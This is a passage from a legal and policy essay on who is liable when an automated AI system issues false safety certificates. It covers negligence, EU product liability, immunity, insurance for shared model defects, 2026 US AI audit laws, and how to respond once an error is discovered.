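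| Firm that ran the system | Negligence | It took on part of the assessment and did it carelessly | It followed the body's instructions |
| Developer | Liability for a defective product, or negligence | The system was defective, and the defect contributed to her injury | The body misused the system or gave it bad instructions |
| Building owner | Duty to keep the building safe, or fraud | The owner knew or should have known about the doors | It reasonably relied on competent inspectors |

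If an employed inspector had carelessly passed the doors, the body would automatically be liable for her mistake, as employers generally are for what their employees do at work. An AI system is not an employee and cannot be negligent in law. The resident must therefore show that people at the body were at fault, for example by buying a system that nobody had tested on stairwell doors.

It is unclear what standard a court would apply. Suppose human inspectors wrongly pass three unsafe buildings in 100 and the system passes only one (both figures are invented). The body can argue that it acted responsibly because automation cut these errors by two thirds. The resident can reply that any competent inspector would have noticed *this* door. The body probably wins if the court judges the decision to automate, and the resident probably wins if it judges the individual assessment. Judging the individual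 assessment seems closer to what the body promises by issuing a certificate, that somebody has properly assessed her building. It would also stop the body from escaping a duty by giving the work to a machine.

She must also show that the carelessness made a difference. If the owner would have left the doors as they were and let the flats anyway, a refusal to certify might not have protected her. In the implant case, the French courts could be confident that the carelessness had made a difference, because a single unannounced visit would have revealed the wrong gel.

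A separate firm might run the system for the certification body, as TÜV's French subsidiary carried out audits for TÜV. The Cour de cassation held the subsidiary liable for its own failures in the checks, although it had argued that only the notified body was responsible for certificates. A firm that only hosted the software would have done much less and should have a better defence.

Firms cannot easily blame the system itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer about C$650 for negligent misrepresentation. Because he was the airline's customer, the case did not raise the question of liability to strangers.

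The owner is often the most obviously responsible defendant, particularly if it forged a maintenance log. But an honest owner can sometimes use the certificate as a defence. In *Haseldine v. Daw* (1941), a lift fell in a London block of flats after engineers had repaired it badly. The English Court of Appeal held that the landlord had done enough by hiring a competent firm, and that the injured visitor should recover from the engineers. If the owner of the burned building wins on this argument, the resident depends on her claim against the certifier. She may also depend on it if the owner is dishonest and, like PIP, has no money left. A company that lost money by trusting one of the audit reports in the Delve allegations could also have to rely on a claim against the certifier, which *Ultramares* and *Caparo* make harder to win.

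### The EU's new rules on defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under a 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether that directive covers software. Under the new directive, software is a product, including an AI system that customers use over the internet, and its developer is the manufacturer. A body that builds a system for its own use is also a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

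The resident must still prove that the system was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive helps her in several ways:

1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results on photographs of doors. The court must protect trade secrets.
2. If the developer fails to disclose this evidence, the court presumes that the system was defective. It does the same if the system broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
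3. If the system was defective and the injury is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
4. If technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult despite the disclosure, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The company that supplied the underlying language model may also be liable, as the maker of a component. Its best defence would be that the fault came from the design of the fire system or from instructions the developer gave the supplier. Neither company can use a disclaimer in its licence to avoid liability to the resident.

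Proving a defect could be difficult, since even a good system will issue some false certificates. Rerunning the system with details changed would help. If changing a letterhead reverses approvals, the resident has evidence of a flaw in every copy of the system, without anyone having to establish exactly why it passed her building. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court of Justice held that when a group of pacemakers is abnormally likely to fail, a court may treat each one as defective without proof that it has failed. A court might reason similarly about copies of a model.

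The developer's most interesting argument would be that a certificate is information. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A woman who followed the advice was hurt, but the Court of Justice held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble likewise says that information is not a product. The resident would answer that she is suing over software that could not recognise an open door, and that the certificate is only the means by which this failure harmed her. Her argument seems better. Software that misses tumours on scans also harms patients only through what it reports, and it would be strange if a directive written to cover software excluded it.

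The kinds of loss are much more restricted. These examples are invented.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The resident's burns and a medically recognised trauma | Yes |
| Her furniture, and a laptop she used for both work and leisure | Yes |
| Ovens belonging to a café on the ground floor | No, because they were used only for business |
| The building, owned by a company | No, because only individuals can claim |
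| The €40,000 that a buyer overpaid for a flat | No, because it is purely financial |

The buyer must therefore rely on national law and prove that somebody was at fault. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made such claims somewhat easier by letting courts presume, in certain cases, that a defendant's proven fault had caused the AI system's output. It could have applied to purely financial losses where national law recognised them. But it would not have created a duty of care towards strangers, so it would not have helped a buyer who would lose under a rule like the one in *Caparo*. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

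### Michigan's automated findings of fraud

Public bodies that automate their findings face other claims. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system built by outside contractors, to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. One of its methods was to spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. Suppose a worker earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits. MiDAS would attribute $500 to every week, including those for which she had truthfully reported no income.

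The system then sent her a questionnaire, often through an online account that she no longer checked, and treated silence as grounds for a finding of fraud. The agency could demand the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, and take the money from her wages and tax refunds. The state reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. A later review found error rates of 85% in about 40,000 cases that MiDAS had decided alone and 44% in about 22,600 cases in which staff were involved. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but many findings were wrong even when staff were involved.

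Governments are often immune from ordinary negligence claims, so the workers sued Michigan under its state constitution for taking their property without a fair procedure. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could claim money on this basis. The state agreed to settle for $20 million that October.

Workers also sued the contractors in federal court. In 2018 a judge let constitutional claims against them proceed, without deciding whether the contractors were liable. A contractor can argue that it built what the agency ordered. That argument has some force if the agency decided that silence would count against people, but it is much weaker if the contractor's own code calculated earnings wrongly.

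The constitutional claim would not help the injured resident if a public authority ran the fire system, because a false approval takes nothing from her directly, whereas Michigan had taken money from the workers. The owner of a building that the authority wrongly refused to approve might have a better claim, so here too the law could encourage a cautious official to approve.

### Immunity for judges, arbitrators and their machines

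Judges are an exception, because nobody can sue them over their decisions. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved, without a hearing, a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. The girl was told she was having her appendix out. The US Supreme Court held that the judge was immune even if he had made a grave error. Without this immunity, judges might consider which party was likely to sue them when deciding a case, and losing parties could reopen any dispute by suing the judge.

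Arbitrators have a similar immunity in the United States, and courts there have extended it to the organisations that administer arbitrations. In England, the Arbitration Act 1996 protects arbitrators, and their employees and agents, unless they act in bad faith.

Certifiers generally do not have an arbitrator's immunity from being sued. In *Sutcliffe v. Thackrah* (1974), an architect had certified payments to a builder for defective work, and the builder became insolvent. The architect claimed immunity as an arbitrator because he had to be fair to both sides. The House of Lords rejected the claim because nobody had asked him to resolve a dispute. The fire certification body would be refused immunity for the same reason, even if it published reasons and allowed appeals as a court does.

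An AI system that drafts arbitral awards is a harder case. The system itself needs no immunity, because nobody can sue it, but the argument for making its supplier immune is stronger than it first appears. If a roofer lost his claim and sued the supplier on the ground that a sound system would have drafted an award in his favour, the court would have to try the roofing dispute again, which arbitration was supposed to prevent. A supplier that had to pay such claims might also adjust its system to favour whichever kind of party sued more often.

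American law grants immunity according to the work somebody does. In *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a court reporter who had failed for years to produce a trial transcript was not immune. Her work was essential to the judge's, but she was not immune because recording what people say does not involve deciding anything between the parties. An AI supplier designs its system before the dispute exists and sells it for use in thousands of other disputes. This looks more like building a tool for a judge than like judging, even though the tool drafts the decision.

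Suppliers should therefore probably not be immune from claims about defects that someone can prove without retrying a case. For example, a court could check whether a system awards less to claimants who write poor English by comparing its results on matched files, without deciding who was right in the original dispute. A party who only thinks the award was wrong should have to challenge the award rather than sue the supplier.

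A claim against the American Arbitration Association would test this distinction, because the association both administers arbitrations and supplies the AI Arbitrator. Its immunity as an administrator might well cover a complaint about whom it appointed. If that immunity also covered faults in the software, the roofer could recover nothing from the association for supplying a bad draft, or from the human arbitrator, who would be immune for adopting it.

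## How to set a liability rule for automated certification

Under present law, what a certification body pays for a false certificate depends largely on whether the victim was injured and how much she can prove. Legislators could instead write a rule for automated certificates. They would want to know how much care the rule makes the body take, how much it adds to the price of a certificate, whether it leaves the body a reason to admit mistakes, and how much victims receive.

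### The value of one more check

Suppose the body issues 10,000 fire certificates a year (all figures for this case are invented). Half a per cent, or 50, are false. Most of these do no harm because no fire starts, but five lead to losses averaging €400,000 each. The expected loss is therefore €2 million a year, or €200 per certificate issued.

For €60 a building, the body could have an inspector watch by video while the caretaker closes each stairwell door. This check would cost €600,000 a year and save €1 million in losses by halving false certificates. It is worth buying, but unless the body is liable for the losses, it pays for the check while other people receive most of the benefit.

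The table shows what a body that cares only about money would do under each rule. It assumes that everyone with a valid claim wins and that a careless body pays only for losses the check would have prevented.

| Rule | Does the body buy the check? | Yearly cost to the body | Paid to victims | Loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | €0 | €0 | €2 million |
| Negligence | Yes | €600,000 | €0 | €1 million |
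| Negligence, with fault presumed if records are missing | Yes, and it keeps its records | €600,000 plus storage | €0 | €1 million |
| Strict liability | Yes | €1.6 million | €1 million | €0 |
| Strict liability, capped at €50,000 a claim | No | €250,000 | €250,000 | €1.75 million |
| Compensation fund with a flat levy | No | €2 million | €2 million | €0 |

### How the rules differ

Under a negligence rule, a court asks whether the body should have bought the check. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a precaution is required when it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. By that test, a body is negligent if it skips a €600,000 check that would prevent €1 million in expected harm. A body that buys the check adds €60 to the price of each certificate and owes nothing for the 25 false certificates that remain.

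In practice, a resident may not know the check existed, or be able to show it would have caught the problem with her door. If fewer than 60% of valid claims succeed, the body expects to save less than €600,000 in damages and will not buy the check. A negligence rule also discourages the body from being candid, because its own tests can become evidence against it.

Under strict liability, the body pays for every loss from a false certificate, however careful it was. The resident still has to prove that the certificate was false and contributed to her loss, but she doesn't have to reconstruct how the system was tested. The price rises by €160, of which €60 is for the check and €100 for the remaining losses. The body also has a reason to look for its own errors, since it will pay for them whether or not it knew about them. It may still want to hide evidence that a building was unsafe when it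 was approved.

A certifier can fairly object that it did not wedge the door open or forge the maintenance log. The law could let it recover its payout from an owner who did, although that is worth little if the owner is bankrupt. A more serious worry is that the certifier will turn away difficult buildings. If an old building has a 5% chance of receiving a false certificate, and one false certificate in ten leads to a €400,000 loss, approving the building will cost the certifier €2,000 on average. If its fee is €500, it will refuse, charge more or send an inspector. An inspection would be welcome, but if it refuses, tenants could lose their homes in a safe building.

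Presuming fault when records are missing removes the certification body's incentive to lose them. Suppose a resident has a 50% chance of proving carelessness with the full record and 10% without it. For a €400,000 loss, losing the record cuts the body's expected payment from €200,000 to €40,000. Under the presumption, the body must prove that it was careful, which is hard without the record. The EU's new product liability rules treat developers who withhold evidence similarly. Regulators should list the required records in advance and let the body rebut the presumption, for instance if a fire destroyed its servers. The presumption won't help a resident who has the full record but can't find the fault in it.

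With liability capped at €50,000 a claim, the body pays €250,000 a year for its five losses. The check would save it half of that, €125,000, so it won't spend €600,000 on the check. The cap would have to be at least €240,000 for the check to pay for itself. A low cap adds only €25 to the price of a certificate because the victims bear most of the loss, and those with the worst injuries bear the most. It also gives the body little to gain from either hiding errors or finding them. A cap on the total from a single defect would do less damage than a cap on each claim, because it could leave the five ordinary losses fully compensated.

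A compensation fund pays victims without deciding who was at fault. Such funds often appear only after a disaster. Glinski and Rott, in *The Role and Liability of Certification Organisations in Transnational Value Chains*, discuss the collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, where subsidiaries of TÜV Rheinland and Bureau Veritas had conducted social audits. Companies and other donors paid voluntarily into a victims' fund, which reached its $30 million target in June 2015, more than two years after the collapse. A levy on every certificate would raise the money in advance.

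A flat levy has the drawback of charging a careful body as much as a careless one. The levy could instead depend on how many false certificates inspectors find in a random sample of the buildings each body has certified. A fund is probably the best arrangement for disclosure, because a body can hand over its records without losing a lawsuit. Letting the fund reclaim money from careless bodies would encourage care but remove some of that advantage.

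### When careless certifiers are cheaper

The owner chooses the certifier, and may prefer a cheap one that asks few questions. In *External conformity assessment procedures for high-risk AI-systems*, Winau, Kaiser and colleagues modelled this problem for the private bodies that assess AI systems under European law, using the 2021 draft of the AI Act. Some certifiers in their model examine products properly, while others issue "courtesy certificates", and customers can't tell them apart. Competition pushes fees down towards the cost of the work. Careless certifiers have lower costs, so the careful ones leave the market and users can no longer learn anything from a certificate.

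Liability and fines can reverse this. In the model, careless certification is unprofitable if the fee is less than the expected penalty per certificate. That penalty is the share of applicants who don't comply, multiplied by the chance that a false certificate is discovered and by the damages and fines that follow. Suppose the fee is €500, 5% of the buildings are unsafe and one false certificate in ten is discovered. Damages and fines must then exceed €100,000 per discovered false certificate, because 0.05 × 0.1 × €100,000 is €500. If damages are capped at €50,000 and there are no fines, the expected penalty is only €250, and careless certification remains profitable.

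The model optimistically assumes that every discovered error leads to both a claim and a fine. Winau and colleagues note that private claims work only if the people affected can recognise a false certificate, whereas fines can help to pay for supervisors who look for false certificates. The draft AI Act they studied expressly provided for fining certification bodies only if they misinformed the authorities. The final Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of several of their duties. A fire regulator with similar powers could penalise false certificates it found in sample inspections, without waiting for a fire.

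### One defect in every copy

So far the errors have been scattered. Now suppose there is also a 2% chance each year that a defect in the model makes 10% of the certificates false. In such a year the body issues 1,000 false certificates, and if one in ten again leads to a loss, the 100 losses cost €40 million. On average, this adds only about €800,000 a year, or €80 per certificate. A clean record is weak evidence of low risk, because even with this risk the body has an 82% chance of going ten years without such a defect.

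The body earns €5 million a year in fees. If it had €5 million to pay 100 victims, each would receive €50,000, the same as under the low cap. When many claims arrive together, victims can therefore recover no more under strict liability than the body's assets and insurance can cover.

An insurer can manage scattered errors by covering many certifiers. With 100 bodies like this one, it would expect 500 ordinary losses a year, costing €200 million, and chance would typically move that cost by only about €9 million. It could also manage serious defects if the 100 bodies used unrelated systems. About two bodies would have a bad year at any one time, and hardly ever more than six, so the insurer could plan for €240 million.

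If all 100 bodies use the same model, their bad years coincide. Most years bring no losses, but once in 50 years the losses total €4 billion. The average is €80 million a year, the same as with unrelated systems. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, so this insurer would need enough to cover the whole €4 billion. If investors wanted an 8% return, that capital would cost about €320 per certificate, four times the expected loss. With unrelated systems, it would cost about €19.

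A home insurer limits this kind of risk by not covering every house on one stretch of coast. An insurer of certificates would have to know which model each body used, even when products with different names ran on the same model. A second opinion from another copy of the model would barely reduce the risk, but having a person look at the doors could reduce it a great deal.

### What insurers exclude and what they cover

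Some insurers now have policy wording that excludes AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI, a term it defines widely enough to include systems that write text. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Certifiers depend on professional liability insurance, so a certifier whose policy contained this exclusion would probably have no cover for its automated certificates.

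Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI that performs worse than expected. Such cover could suit a body whose system got worse after an update, but it might not pay for the 50 false certificates in an ordinary year, because the system would then be performing as expected. The limit matters just as much, because a policy that pays up to €10 million would cover five years of ordinary losses but only a quarter of the losses from one shared defect.

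Regulators sometimes require certifiers to have insurance. The AI Act requires it of notified bodies unless the state assumes their liability. ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, calls for adequate arrangements to cover liability, such as insurance or reserves. A fire regulator that adopted either rule would need to read the exclusions in each certifier's policy, because a certifier could hold a valid policy that doesn't cover its main activity.

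For physical injuries, the best rule is probably to make the body strictly liable for each loss up to the amount it could insure, and to have a fund pay the rest after a shared defect. American law on nuclear accidents is similar. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and all the operators contribute if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. Bodies should contribute more to a certification fund if they share a model with many others, and less if they send people to inspect a random sample. For purely financial losses, negligence with the presumption about records may be enough, since a buyer or lender can often pay for her own inspection first.

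### The 2026 laws on auditing AI developers

Three American state laws passed in 2026 deal with people who audit AI companies. Their drafters had to decide who may certify and how much protection a certificate should give, although the laws concern certifying AI rather than using AI to certify other things.

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire these organisations, which may charge market rates but may not let their payment depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them that consider, among other things, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and misleading audit reports.

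Early versions of the bill protected developers much more than the enacted law does. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes one that would have given civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model if a designated private body had certified it. Another, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

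Dropping the immunity was sensible because an injured person may have nobody left to claim from if a certificate protects its holder from being sued and the certifier owes nothing to strangers. A certificate should reduce its holder's liability only to the extent that the certifier takes on that liability.

AB 1405, which became law on the same day, regulates auditors' conduct. From January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out audits of AI systems' compliance with Californian law must first register with the state. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to sign and date a statement that they followed the rules, describe anything they did not assess, and keep the evidence for at least ten years. They may not audit their own work. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving notice and a chance to put things right, and can refer the case to the Attorney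 General. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy some of these requirements.

Illinois's SB 315 makes audits compulsory for the largest AI developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that this duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise.

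As these sources describe them, none of these laws gives injured people a new right to sue a careless auditor. In California, the auditor can lose its designation or registration. In Illinois, the penalties Morrison Foerster lists apply to developers and run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A victim would have to rely on the general law of negligence, under which it is difficult to recover from an auditor with whom the victim had no prior relationship.

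The laws don't directly address audits performed by AI either. Both Californian laws define an "AI auditor" as a person or organisation that audits AI, so a model could not register in its own name. AB 1405 does not forbid a registered firm from having a model do most of the work, but the firm must exercise independent professional judgment and assign individuals who together have the necessary skills, so signing whatever the model produced would be risky. The ban on auditing one's own work applies to the auditor, not to its tools, so it would not clearly cover a firm that used a developer's model to audit that developer. The firm might still breach its general duty of independence.

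Congress may replace some of these rules. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the federal FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most capable models to submit to review by independent verification organisations. In September, Jay Obernolte, one of the politicians behind the wider package, hoped for a committee hearing in November.

### What to put in the contracts

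The fire certification body need not wait for legislation. It can settle much of this in its contracts with the model's supplier, the building owners and its insurer:

1. The supplier tells the body before changing the model, and warns it within a day if any other customer finds a defect that could affect certificates.
2. The supplier pays an agreed share of losses from a shared defect and proves each year that it has insurance or reserves to do so.
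3. The owner consents to unannounced visits and lets the body contact tenants, insurers and lenders directly.
4. Tenants may enforce the body's promise to assess the building with reasonable care, even though they didn't sign the contract.
5. The owner may not claim damages for a suspension that the body ordered in good faith on reasonable evidence.
6. The insurer confirms in writing that the policy covers automated certificates, and states the limit for all claims from one defect.

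The fourth term addresses the problem that defeated the implant patients' contract claim in Germany. Glinski and Rott explain that German courts can infer protection for third parties from a contract's purpose and the requirements of good faith, even if the parties never agreed to it. A tenant would be much safer with an express promise. The fifth term reduces the pressure to approve that the German court saw in TÜV's position and that Winau and colleagues also criticise. It should not protect a body that suspends certificates carelessly.

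### After an error comes to light

Suppose a tester discovers that the system has been approving buildings because their inspection reports carry a familiar letterhead. The certification body should immediately stop the system from issuing certificates for every inspection firm, since the defect may be wider than the test revealed. It should also suspend the 400 certificates that rest on this firm's reports, which means it no longer vouches for those buildings until somebody has checked them again. It should withdraw a certificate if the building fails that check. Emptying 400 buildings overnight could do more harm than possibly defective fire doors, so the regulator might let residents stay if the owner pays for fire patrols, as many English owners did after the Grenfell fire.

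The body then has to tell the people who rely on the certificates. ISO/IEC 17065 requires it to correct its public information so that nothing suggests a suspended certificate is still valid. But few tenants look at a certifier's register, and an owner who is trying to sell may not pass on a letter. The body should therefore put a notice in each building and write to the insurers and lenders it knows about. The notice should say what may be wrong, what residents should do in the meantime and when an inspector will come. The body should also tell the regulator and the supplier quickly, because other bodies may be using the same model.

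Inspectors should re-examine every affected building, starting with those where a fire would endanger the most people. Running the files through a corrected model can help set the order, but the correction may have missed part of the defect. At €300 a visit, inspecting 400 buildings costs €120,000. If nobody can tell which certificates are affected, inspecting all 10,000 costs €3 million. That is still far less than the losses it could prevent in a year when a shared defect threatens €40 million of losses, even if half of them have already happened. The body should also check its refusals and any certificates from earlier years that are still in force. The same defect may have led the model to reject safe buildings whose inspectors had unfamiliar letterheads.

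Owners may want to appeal against a withdrawal, and tenants against a decision to reinstate a certificate. ISO/IEC 17065 requires someone who was not involved in the original certification to decide the appeal, or to review and approve the decision. For an automated certificate, that should also rule out another copy of the same model. A suspension should normally stay in force until the appeal is over, because an owner's lost rent is easier to make up than the harm a fire does to a tenant. Since the owner may lose rent during the appeal, the certification body should promise a decision within days. If the dispute is about whether a door closes, the person hearing the appeal should check the door in person.
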